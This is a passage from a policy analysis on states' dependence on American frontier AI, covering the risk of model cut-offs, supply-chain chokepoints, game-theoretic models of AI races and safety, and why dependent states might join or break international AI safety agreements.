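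These costs make a broad cut-off hard to sustain. But they restrain the government less than they seem to, because the company loses the revenue while the government makes the decision. A narrower order would also cost less. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their staff are foreign nationals, and developers may learn to sort their customers the same way. Once they can exclude one country without inconveniencing Americans, a threat to cut that country off becomes more credible.

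The settlement also increased the potential for surveillance, known as the panopticon effect. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. It has now promised to notify the American government of significant misuse and to share its threat intelligence with the government before publishing it. This is a reasonable way to catch attackers, but it means that a foreign ministry using the model has to trust both Anthropic and the American government.

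President Emmanuel Macron responded by warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might turn off overnight. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers took the episode as proof that the EU needed its own AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that countries might turn to Chinese AI instead. In Australia, the episode intensified the dispute over managed dependence.

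### What dependent states can withhold

Several dependent states supply things that American developers need. The table lists the main ones and how a refusal to supply them would work.

| What they hold | Main holders | How fast a refusal would hurt | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Slowly, or sooner if ASML also stopped repairs | American parts; reliance on American defence |
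| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | Within months | American tools and customers; reliance on American defence |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months | Micron as a partial substitute; American tools and defence |
| Sites and electricity | Gulf states and others | At once for a running data centre, over years for a planned one | Most AI compute is in the United States, and other hosts compete |
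| Customers | Europe, India, Japan and others | Gradually | They lose the service, and must act together |

A country can hold a chokepoint without being able to use it. So far, the first three chokepoints have mostly served American policy. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, at Washington's urging. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, then one of its largest customers, in 2020, just after the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. South Korean companies stopped selling high-bandwidth memory to China after a similar rule in December 2024.

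Washington could do this because the suppliers need American inputs. ASML's San Diego site builds the light source for its best machines. TSMC's factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and its customers design their chips mainly with American software. If the Dutch government refused to supply American chipmakers, the United States could block parts that ASML needs to supply any customer. This would also hurt the United States, but its economy is much larger, and the Netherlands has no other company like ASML.

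China's control of rare earths, metals used in motors and chipmaking equipment, gives it a chokepoint it can use. In October 2025 it announced sweeping licence requirements for them. Within weeks China had agreed to suspend the requirements for a year, and the United States had agreed to suspend a new rule that extended its export blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. China mines and refines these metals largely with its own technology and does not rely on American troops, advantages that the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea lack.

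Cutting off a model also works faster than cutting off lithography machines. An American company can stop serving a model within hours, whereas a ban on new machines leaves every existing factory running. Such a ban could still do great damage eventually. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so at that pace a year without any new chips would leave everyone with about a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. That includes the countries that imposed the ban, whose biggest companies would also lose most of their income.

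Dependent states can therefore use what they supply more effectively to deter a cut-off than to make demands. A Dutch or Korean threat to retaliate is more believable if an American cut-off has already hurt them and if several suppliers share the cost of retaliating. Washington might also be deterred if it is merely unsure whether they would retaliate. Chatham House advises countries to specialise in one or two parts of the supply chain, adopt powers to block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and trade what they supply for long-term access to models or compute.

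The United Arab Emirates has already used its energy and money to gain access to compute. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the country has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, which left it less free to choose another partner.

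The one source of leverage nearly every country has is its customers. Foreign users bring in a growing share of American developers' revenue, which gives the companies a reason to resist a cut-off. But a country that withdraws its customers in protest gives up the service, and losing one country rarely matters to the seller. Most states in Africa and Latin America control no chokepoint that would give them more leverage.

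### When a cut-off would hurt most

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy (2026) sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", which is how far the best systems are ahead of free or inexpensive substitutes.

| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
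| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, developers find ways to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its models quickly pull away from China's. Security agencies then push to limit access to the best models, and allies lobby for access.

Under the rule for threats, the premium determines how much of its loss a country can recover by using a substitute. If the premium is small, the country can replace a model it loses, and adapting its economy to the technology is the harder task. If the premium is large, the time the country has depends on the speed of AI progress. When progress is slow, last year's model stays useful while the government negotiates, but when it is fast, each month of exclusion does more harm than the last.

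AI is now progressing fast, but open-weight models trail by only a few months, so the advantage of the best closed models looks fairly small for general work. It is larger in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the British and American tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A country could therefore lose little by switching to an open model for translation, but a good deal by doing so for network defence. Woodward and Rogoyski add that attackers don't need permission, since they can strip the safeguards from open models or misuse ordinary accounts on closed ones. A country may then have to face near-frontier attacks with older defences. Still, much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the newest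 model.

The premium also depends on whether developers keep releasing open models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Compliance Week points out that China has had a system for vetting AI before release since 2023, and would need to add little to it to control who gets a finished model.

The United States might restrict Chinese open models as well. In July 2026, after reports that officials were considering this, a group speaking for 179 founders and companies wrote to oppose it. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. If the United States extended such limits to its allies, it could block both an ally's first choice of model and its fallback.

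Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully downloaded weights and the servers to run them, which they estimate would cost a small state between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can switch off that copy, but it falls further behind the frontier over time. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year and a country downloads a model that is four months behind, a year without a newer download raises the leader's advantage from a factor of about 2.2 to 10^(16/12), or about 22.

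### GPS and Galileo

Allies have built their own version of an American technology before, even though the United States had not cut them off from it. The American military, which runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), deliberately limited the civilian signal's accuracy to about 100 metres until May 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis.

European governments agreed in 2002 to fund Galileo, a rival to GPS, despite American objections. It had cost about €10 billion by the time it began service in December 2016. Russia revived its own satellite navigation system, and China built one too.

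The United States adapted by agreeing with the EU in 2004 on signals that would let one receiver use both GPS and Galileo, and would let American forces jam Galileo in a war zone without losing their own military signal. Ordinary phones now use several systems at once, so a threat to withhold GPS has lost most of its force against their users.

Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even harder to believe for AI than they were for GPS, because the service belongs to private companies with shareholders and creditors to satisfy. So the motive for building an alternative is at least as strong, but the task is much harder. A navigation satellite that works well today will still work in ten years, so Europe could take nearly 15 years to bring Galileo into service and still end up with a system equal to GPS. A frontier model can fall behind in months. Anton Leicht's proposal for a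 shared frontier model, as Reed reports it, would cost about $500 billion over four years, more than 40 times what Galileo had cost when it began service.

Britain helped pay for Galileo and made important parts of it, but lost access to its encrypted signal for governments and armed forces when it left the EU.

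## How the prospect of dependency changes the incentive to race

A government that fears losing access to foreign frontier AI has a reason to want its own. Building it becomes dangerous when a state or company races, meaning that it skips tests and safeguards to get there sooner. Whether dependency lasts affects how tempting racing is, because it changes how much a state loses by coming second.

### The race model

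*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. A more capable team can therefore take more precautions than its rivals and still win, while a weaker team can win only by taking fewer.

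A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e*, called enmity, is what a team loses when a rival's AI succeeds instead of its own. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than a rival's win. But the team also adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

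s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety level. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
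| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities adds to the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

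### Dependency as enmity

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can be high because the technology matters so much, as well as because the rivals hate each other. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany, but even bitter rivals don't take many risks to build a slightly better tank. Expected dependency raises enmity by making it worse to lose the race, so it can affect allies too. A government on good terms with Washington may still expect to lose a great deal if it can never replace American AI.

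A two-state example shows how much this matters. If both states are careful, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. A state that rushes alone wins 80% of the time. Any win by a rusher ends in disaster 20% of the time, and two rushers win equally often. The average payoff to one state is then:

- both careful: 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e) = 1 − 0.5e
- it rushes alone: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.84 − 0.2e
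- only its rival rushes: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8(1 − e) = 0.84 − 0.64e
- both rush: 0.4 + 0.4(1 − e) = 0.8 − 0.4e

Caution does better against a careful rival if *e* is below 0.16/0.3, or about 0.53, but against a rusher it does better only if *e* is below 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17.

| Enmity | Both careful | Rushes alone | Only rival rushes | Both rush | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 | Caution, whatever the rival does |
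| 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.66 | Whatever the rival does |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.48 | Rushing, whatever the rival does |

Between 0.17 and 0.53, mutual caution and mutual rushing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Above 0.53 the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rush although both would do better if neither did.

The length of the dependency can be turned into a value for *e*. Suppose AI brings a state equal benefits every year, and the state discounts the future by 5% a year. Until it catches up with the winner it loses 60% of each year's benefit, and afterwards it loses nothing. If catching up takes T years,

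e = 0.6 × (1 − 1.05^(−T))

| Years to catch up | Enmity | Result in the two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | Both are careful |
| 10, about as long as Samsung took | 0.23 | Either outcome is stable |
| 42, about as long as Taiwan's chip industry took | 0.52 | Either outcome is stable, but only just |
| Never | 0.60 | Both rush |

The 60% yearly loss is an invented figure, and a good substitute would reduce it. If open-weight models cut the loss to 30%, even permanent dependency would give an enmity of only 0.30, and mutual caution could hold. The quality of substitutes can therefore matter as much as how long a lead lasts. The incentive to race depends on what the government expects about both, and those expectations may be wrong.

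### How concentration works in both directions

Concentration should make the race safer by leaving fewer states able to compete. But if it also makes the winner's position last, it raises enmity, meaning how much each team minds another team winning. These two effects can nearly cancel out. When every team's capability is known to all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 45% chance of disaster for five teams with an enmity of 0.5, and 42% for two teams with an enmity of 1.

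Counting only states also understates the number of competitors, because several American companies compete with one another as well as with China. A race between two states could involve seven or eight developers.

A large lead can make the leader more careful. When two teams know each other's capability, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than the lead, Δ. That win is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while a win by the leader is worth s(1 − e). The laggard gives up if the second figure is at least as large, so the leader can choose a safety level of

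s = Δ / e

or full safety if that exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe at an enmity of 0.3. At 0.6 it can afford only half the full level, and its win ends in disaster half the time. A leader that doubles its lead gains no safety if the prize comes to matter twice as much.

The effect on other states depends on how far behind they are. In the two-state example, rushing alone changes the odds of winning from one to one to four to one. The table applies the same fourfold improvement to states in different positions, each facing one careful rival. If *p* is a state's chance of winning when careful and *q* its chance when rushing, rushing pays when

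e > 0.2 / (1 − p/q)

| State | Wins if careful | Wins if it rushes | Rushing pays above | Gain from rushing when e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 90% | 97% | Never, for e up to 1 | −0.15 |
| Equal rival | 50% | 80% | 0.53 | +0.02 |
| Near-follower | 10% | 31% | 0.30 | +0.06 |
| Dependent state | 1% | 4% | 0.27 | +0.01 |

A leading producer state has little to gain by rushing, because it will probably win anyway. A near-follower gains the most, because it has a real chance of winning, but probably only if it cuts corners on safety. China is both a producer state and a near-follower. A dependent state would gain about 1% of the prize by racing, and the cost of building a frontier model would cancel out that gain. It will depend on another state whoever wins, and it shares the risk of a disaster. It can influence the race mainly by supplying chips, sites or money to one side.

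If a near-follower rushes, the leader in this example stays careful until enmity passes about 0.83, and then rushes too. At an enmity of 0.6, only the follower rushes, which gives a 6% chance of disaster, compared with 20% for two equal states that both rush. At 0.4, however, a lead can make disaster more likely, because a near-follower would still rush, while two equal states that trusted each other could avoid the risk entirely.

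Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which states learn about a technology over time. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard uses it even while behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping China catch up could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much China thinks it would lose by staying behind.

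Stafford and colleagues also warn that making a technology somewhat safer can encourage states to use it sooner. In the example above, halving the chance that a rusher's win ends in disaster, from 20% to 10%, lowers the level of enmity above which the near-follower rushes from 0.30 to 0.15. A follower with an enmity of 0.2 would have been careful before the improvement but would rush after it, raising the overall risk of disaster from zero to 3%. At an enmity of 0.6, the follower would have rushed anyway, but the improvement makes the leader rush too, and the risk rises from 6% to 10%. Above about 0.83, both were already rushing, so the improvement halves the risk from 20% to 10%.

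### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here *k* is capability minus safety, *m* is how decisive a small advantage is, and the *e* on the right is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A state with a 0.2 lead in *k* wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10. States sacrifice more safety in decisive races because the same reduction in safety raises their chance of winning by more.

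Allowing for luck also changes the result about information. States that can see each other's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is usually safer than secrecy, except in very decisive races. With an enmity of 0.9, secrecy becomes safer when *m* reaches about 6.

The researchers take their examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy made that race worse, but public information started another when the launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model,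 so the cases illustrate it but don't test it. Rushing to build missiles is also not quite the same as skipping safety work on a new technology.

Public tests make AI capabilities easier to see than missile programmes, but developers sometimes keep their best models private for months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the effect of such delays in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and both are at risk whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. They race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. A longer delay between building a model and releasing it makes waiting harder to sustain, because a company can secretly build a larger lead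 before its rival responds.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about unreleased models, while Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was safest. They differ largely because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once. Two governments are closer to making such choices over many rounds, where a state can slow down on condition that its rival does, but only if it can see whether the rival has. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China.

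### How bad is coming second?

Most newer papers differ on how much a state loses by coming second and how much risk it takes by rushing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is the most pessimistic. It starts from the usual theory of investment, in which the chance of a costly and irreversible mistake is a reason to wait. It then assumes that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, effectively ends the other's sovereignty. Under that assumption, waiting loses its value, and states abandon safety measures even though they share the risk. This result depends mostly on the assumption about sovereignty, which sets enmity at or near its maximum.

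Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also treat a rival's victory as equal to losing control of AI, yet they think mutual restraint can be stable because a race would be so dangerous that each state prefers restraint if the other shows it too. The two-state example gives the same result if the risk is high enough. With an enmity of 1, a careful state facing a careful rival gets 0.5, and a lone rusher gets 0.8 times its chance of avoiding disaster. Rushing becomes the worse choice once more than 37.5% of rushers' wins end in disaster.

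An enmity of 1 is probably too high. As *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, states would likely rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. The kind of dependency Dos Santos described is milder than conquest, and a country could live with it for decades.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which losing control can be far worse than losing the race. Its measure C compares the cost of losing control with the value of a safe win. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states with moderate uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.2), the formulas give the following thresholds.

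| Loss when the rival wins safely | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | C above 2.16 |
| 0.7 | C below 0.23 | 0.23 to 1.22 | C above 1.22 |

If a government would lose 30% less by coming second, a much smaller fear of losing control is enough to make it pause. Roussel and colleagues also find a situation they call Subversion, in which a careful leader faces a laggard that races, as the near-follower above does.

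Seven researchers argue that pausing is becoming more attractive because experts, the public and governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence is stronger for scientists and voters than for the officials who would decide whether to pause. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

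Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the prize matters to companies. The paper models three developers competing from the time AI automates software engineering for AI research until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership would achieve over 90% of that reduction in risk, or 69% if full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead. These shares depend on the order of the calculation, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65% and 44%.

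The timings and risks come from a scenario rather than from data, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The result shows how much a prize could matter if companies race that fast, but it isn't evidence that they do. Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every finding at once, because nobody could get ahead. Today's open-weight releases fall well short of that because they come late and leave out much of the research.

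### Are states racing?

Governments may not believe the race offers a lasting prize. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that American companies are racing towards AGI and China is not. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mentions neither AGI nor chips, as the Chinese professor Gong Ke noted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*.

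Other China specialists read the record differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites state computing centres and research programmes to argue that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and wide adoption. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, which makes it hard to dismiss the term as a loose translation. But a phrase in a plan is little evidence of how much money Beijing would spend, or how much risk it would take, to pursue AGI.

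American policy is mixed too. The Wire China describes the Trump administration as more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with keeping American chips, cloud services and models dominant worldwide, though the administration still talks about the race as one only one side can win. Most of the spending on superintelligence comes from companies.

The US and Chinese governments can care about dependency without believing in superintelligence. If Washington wants the world to run on American AI, other countries' dependence is itself the goal. China is pursuing self-reliance in chips to avoid becoming dependent. But two suppliers can share the market, and winning customers depends more on price and reliability than on skipping safety tests. This kind of competition probably produces moderate enmity and a great deal of spending, which is poor evidence that a state is cutting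 corners on safety.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement called them the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name is therefore not evidence that either government was discussing superintelligence. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Talks and an incident channel can reduce misunderstandings, but they do not limit what either side builds.

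Mistaken beliefs could still start a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. In the middle range of the two-state example, each side's best choice is to match the other, so an American government that wrongly thought China was rushing would rush. China would then have a reason to do the same.

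## Why a dependent state would join, stay out of or break a safety agreement

Nobody can force a state to sign a treaty or stop it from leaving one. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes that a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* adds two conditions from the same theory: no outsider wants to join, and the members do better together than with no agreement.

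Barrett had in mind problems like pollution and overfishing, where every country gains from the others' restraint even if it doesn't restrain itself. Suppose each state that restrains itself loses 10 but creates a benefit of 4 for every state, including itself. If three states agree to restrain themselves, each gets 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other two would each lose 10 and get only 8, so they would stop too, and the state that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay. But a fourth state would get 12 by staying outside and only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining. The agreement stops at three members even if the world has 20 states, which would each gain 70 if all of them took part.

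Cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most. With a benefit of 6 instead of 4, the agreement stops at two members. With a benefit of 0.1, it needs just over 100 members, who gain almost nothing. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found a similarly wide range in how many countries can cooperate, from fewer than three on some problems to at least 200 on others.

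A state that cannot build frontier AI gives up almost nothing today by agreeing to limits on building it, but its restraint also makes nobody safer. Whether it joins therefore depends mostly on what else the agreement contains.

### What a dependent state would weigh

A dependent state should join if

R + A + V + P > D

R is the extra safety that a state's own membership brings, A is the access to AI it gains, V is the value of having a say in the rules, and P is the penalties it avoids. D is the development it gives up, plus the cost of inspections.

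These terms vary widely between proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), written for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a much narrower set of binding rules, tied to promises of access.

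| Term | Scher and colleagues | Stauffacher |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | A halt to work towards superintelligence | Rules on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse |
| Access | Computing infrastructure for permitted uses | Help with adapting open models, shared regional compute, publicly funded open models |
| Development forgone | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | Almost none today, since the rules start between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP |
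| Penalties for staying out | No AI chips, then sanctions, then disruption of dangerous projects | None set out |
| Voice | A council that starts with the United States and China | Negotiations at the United Nations |

Lower risk is a weaker reason to join than it seems. If the United States and China stop a dangerous project, Ghana is safer whether or not it has signed, so R should include only the safety that Ghana's own signature adds. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) lists six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, cultural subordination, and catastrophe from AI that does not act on human values. A cap on the most powerful models targets the last danger. It would do less to prevent the other five, because weaker models could also cause some version of them.

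Access to AI is therefore the main thing most dependent states stand to gain from joining. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from a network of think tanks that advises the G7, calls this access "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) puts a common framework for testing frontier models and a framework for access to AI infrastructure in the same UN roadmap, which would make it easier to trade commitments on testing for commitments on access.

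A state gives up more by joining a safety agreement if it could otherwise build advanced models. Under the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, France would have to stop training large models at Mistral, while Kenya has no such programme to stop. But the draft also affects countries that keep an open-weight model on their own servers in case a foreign supplier cuts them off. It bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Kimi K3 needs at least 18, so a country could keep it as a fallback only in a monitored facility. MIRI also expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, because it is large relative to their economies, and suggests that richer members share it.

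Penalties work best against weak states because punishing them costs so little. Nvidia would lose little revenue if it stopped selling to Senegal, so a threat to cut off Senegal is much more believable than one to cut off Europe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a scheme in which certified states must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. An uncertified state that exports no AI products would lose no sales under this scheme, but it could lose access to the products it imports. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in the treaty's goal, and that compensation helps make sanctions fair.

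Having a say in the rules has some value even to a state that trains no frontier AI, because the rules can change. Under the draft treaty, according to MIRI, a technical body can tighten the training limits immediately if waiting would endanger security, and the change stands for 30 days unless the council objects. A limit that doesn't affect a country when it signs could, once tightened, end its main research project. According to a UN report that Stauffacher cites, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives. Okolo and Raji report a concern that these countries will adopt European rules that don't suit their societies and that their regulators can't enforce.

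The draft also discourages members from leaving. A withdrawing state must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the remaining members can still act against it if it later races to build superintelligence. But the same terms give a cautious government a reason not to join.

### Why a promise of access may not last

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked in 1995 why states fight when both would prefer a settlement. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot make a believable promise about its later demands. No court will hold it to terms it accepted when it was weaker, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. In Fearon's model the declining state attacks if

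δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance from next year on, c is what fighting costs the declining state, and δ is the weight that states give to next year compared with this one. Take δ as 0.95 and p₁ as 50%. If the rising state's chance will only reach 52%, the declining state never attacks. If it will reach 60%, the declining state attacks even if fighting costs as much as several years of everything in dispute. Speed is what does the damage, and Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. (An essay on LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the argument to states that fear a rival is about to build superintelligence.)

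None of this requires bad faith. Fearon assumes that the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and the problem arises anyway.

A dependent state has to decide whether to give up something now, such as its own AI programme, in return for access to American AI later. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Closing an AI programme would also leave a state less able to resist later demands, because it would lose its engineers and could no longer say that it can manage alone.

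Suppose access is worth 10 a year and the state values each year at 0.95 of the one before. If the producer always keeps its word, the access is worth

10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200

If there is a 20% chance each year that the producer withdraws it for good, it is worth only

10 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 42

A state whose own programme is worth 60 joins in the first case and stays out in the second. It switches from joining to staying out when the yearly risk of withdrawal reaches about 12%. After June 2026, when Washington cut off two models for 18 days, few governments would put that risk at zero. Even without a cutoff, access is again worth 42 if it loses a fifth of its value every year, for example because foreigners get older and older models.

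Doubtful access also makes cheating more attractive. Imagine that a member could run its programme in secret and keep the access as well, but would lose both if inspectors found out. It stays honest only if the chance of discovery is at least

60 / (60 + A)

Inspectors need to catch 23% of cheats when access is worth 200, and 59% when it is worth 42. Barrett argues that a punishment big enough to stop members from leaving will also deter smaller violations, but this works only if the other members notice the violation. A producer that keeps its promises can rely on much weaker inspections.

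The continuity clauses that T7 recommends would help if the producer cares about its reputation. Barrett notes that states have an excellent record of complying with treaties, though this may be because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. The dependent state would be safer if it got something at the start that the producer cannot take back. In the example, a down payment worth about 18 would make up the difference between 42 and 60. The parties could also trade in small steps, so that neither hands over much before seeing what the other does. Fearon's argument supports small steps, since concessions are most dangerous when a single one shifts the balance of power sharply.

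### Why weak states matter later

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold a year. If costs fall at that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today will cost

$1 billion / 3⁴ ≈ $12 million

after four years. At a twofold yearly fall it would cost about $63 million, and at 3.5-fold about $7 million. Most governments could afford any of these sums, even with experiments and skilled staff on top.

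With the computing needed for a given capability falling threefold each year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than the draft treaty's 10²⁴ ban threshold in just over four years, and less than its 10²² monitoring threshold in about eight and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, such as the Transformer design, which cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

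Stauffacher wants his threshold reviewed regularly for the same reason, but lowering it would still leave a gap in his rules. They cover a system only if it exceeds the threshold and also goes well beyond the previous state of the art. If a follower reproduced a dangerous model two years later with a ninth of the computing power, the rules would not apply, because the copy would not go beyond the state of the art.

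In an ordinary market, nobody gains much by reproducing a four-year-old model, since better ones are cheap to rent. But if an agreement stops frontier AI from advancing, whoever breaks the limit gets the most capable system in the world, and doing so keeps getting cheaper unless the research restrictions work. The development a member gives up therefore becomes more valuable after it signs. A fixed amount of access that satisfied a government in 2027 might not satisfy it in 2031.

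A state can also break an agreement without training any AI models itself. It could let a foreign company run banned research in an unmonitored data centre, or offer jobs to researchers whose own countries had banned their work. MIRI takes this seriously because so few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Its draft would forbid members and their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere.

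### A small club of producers

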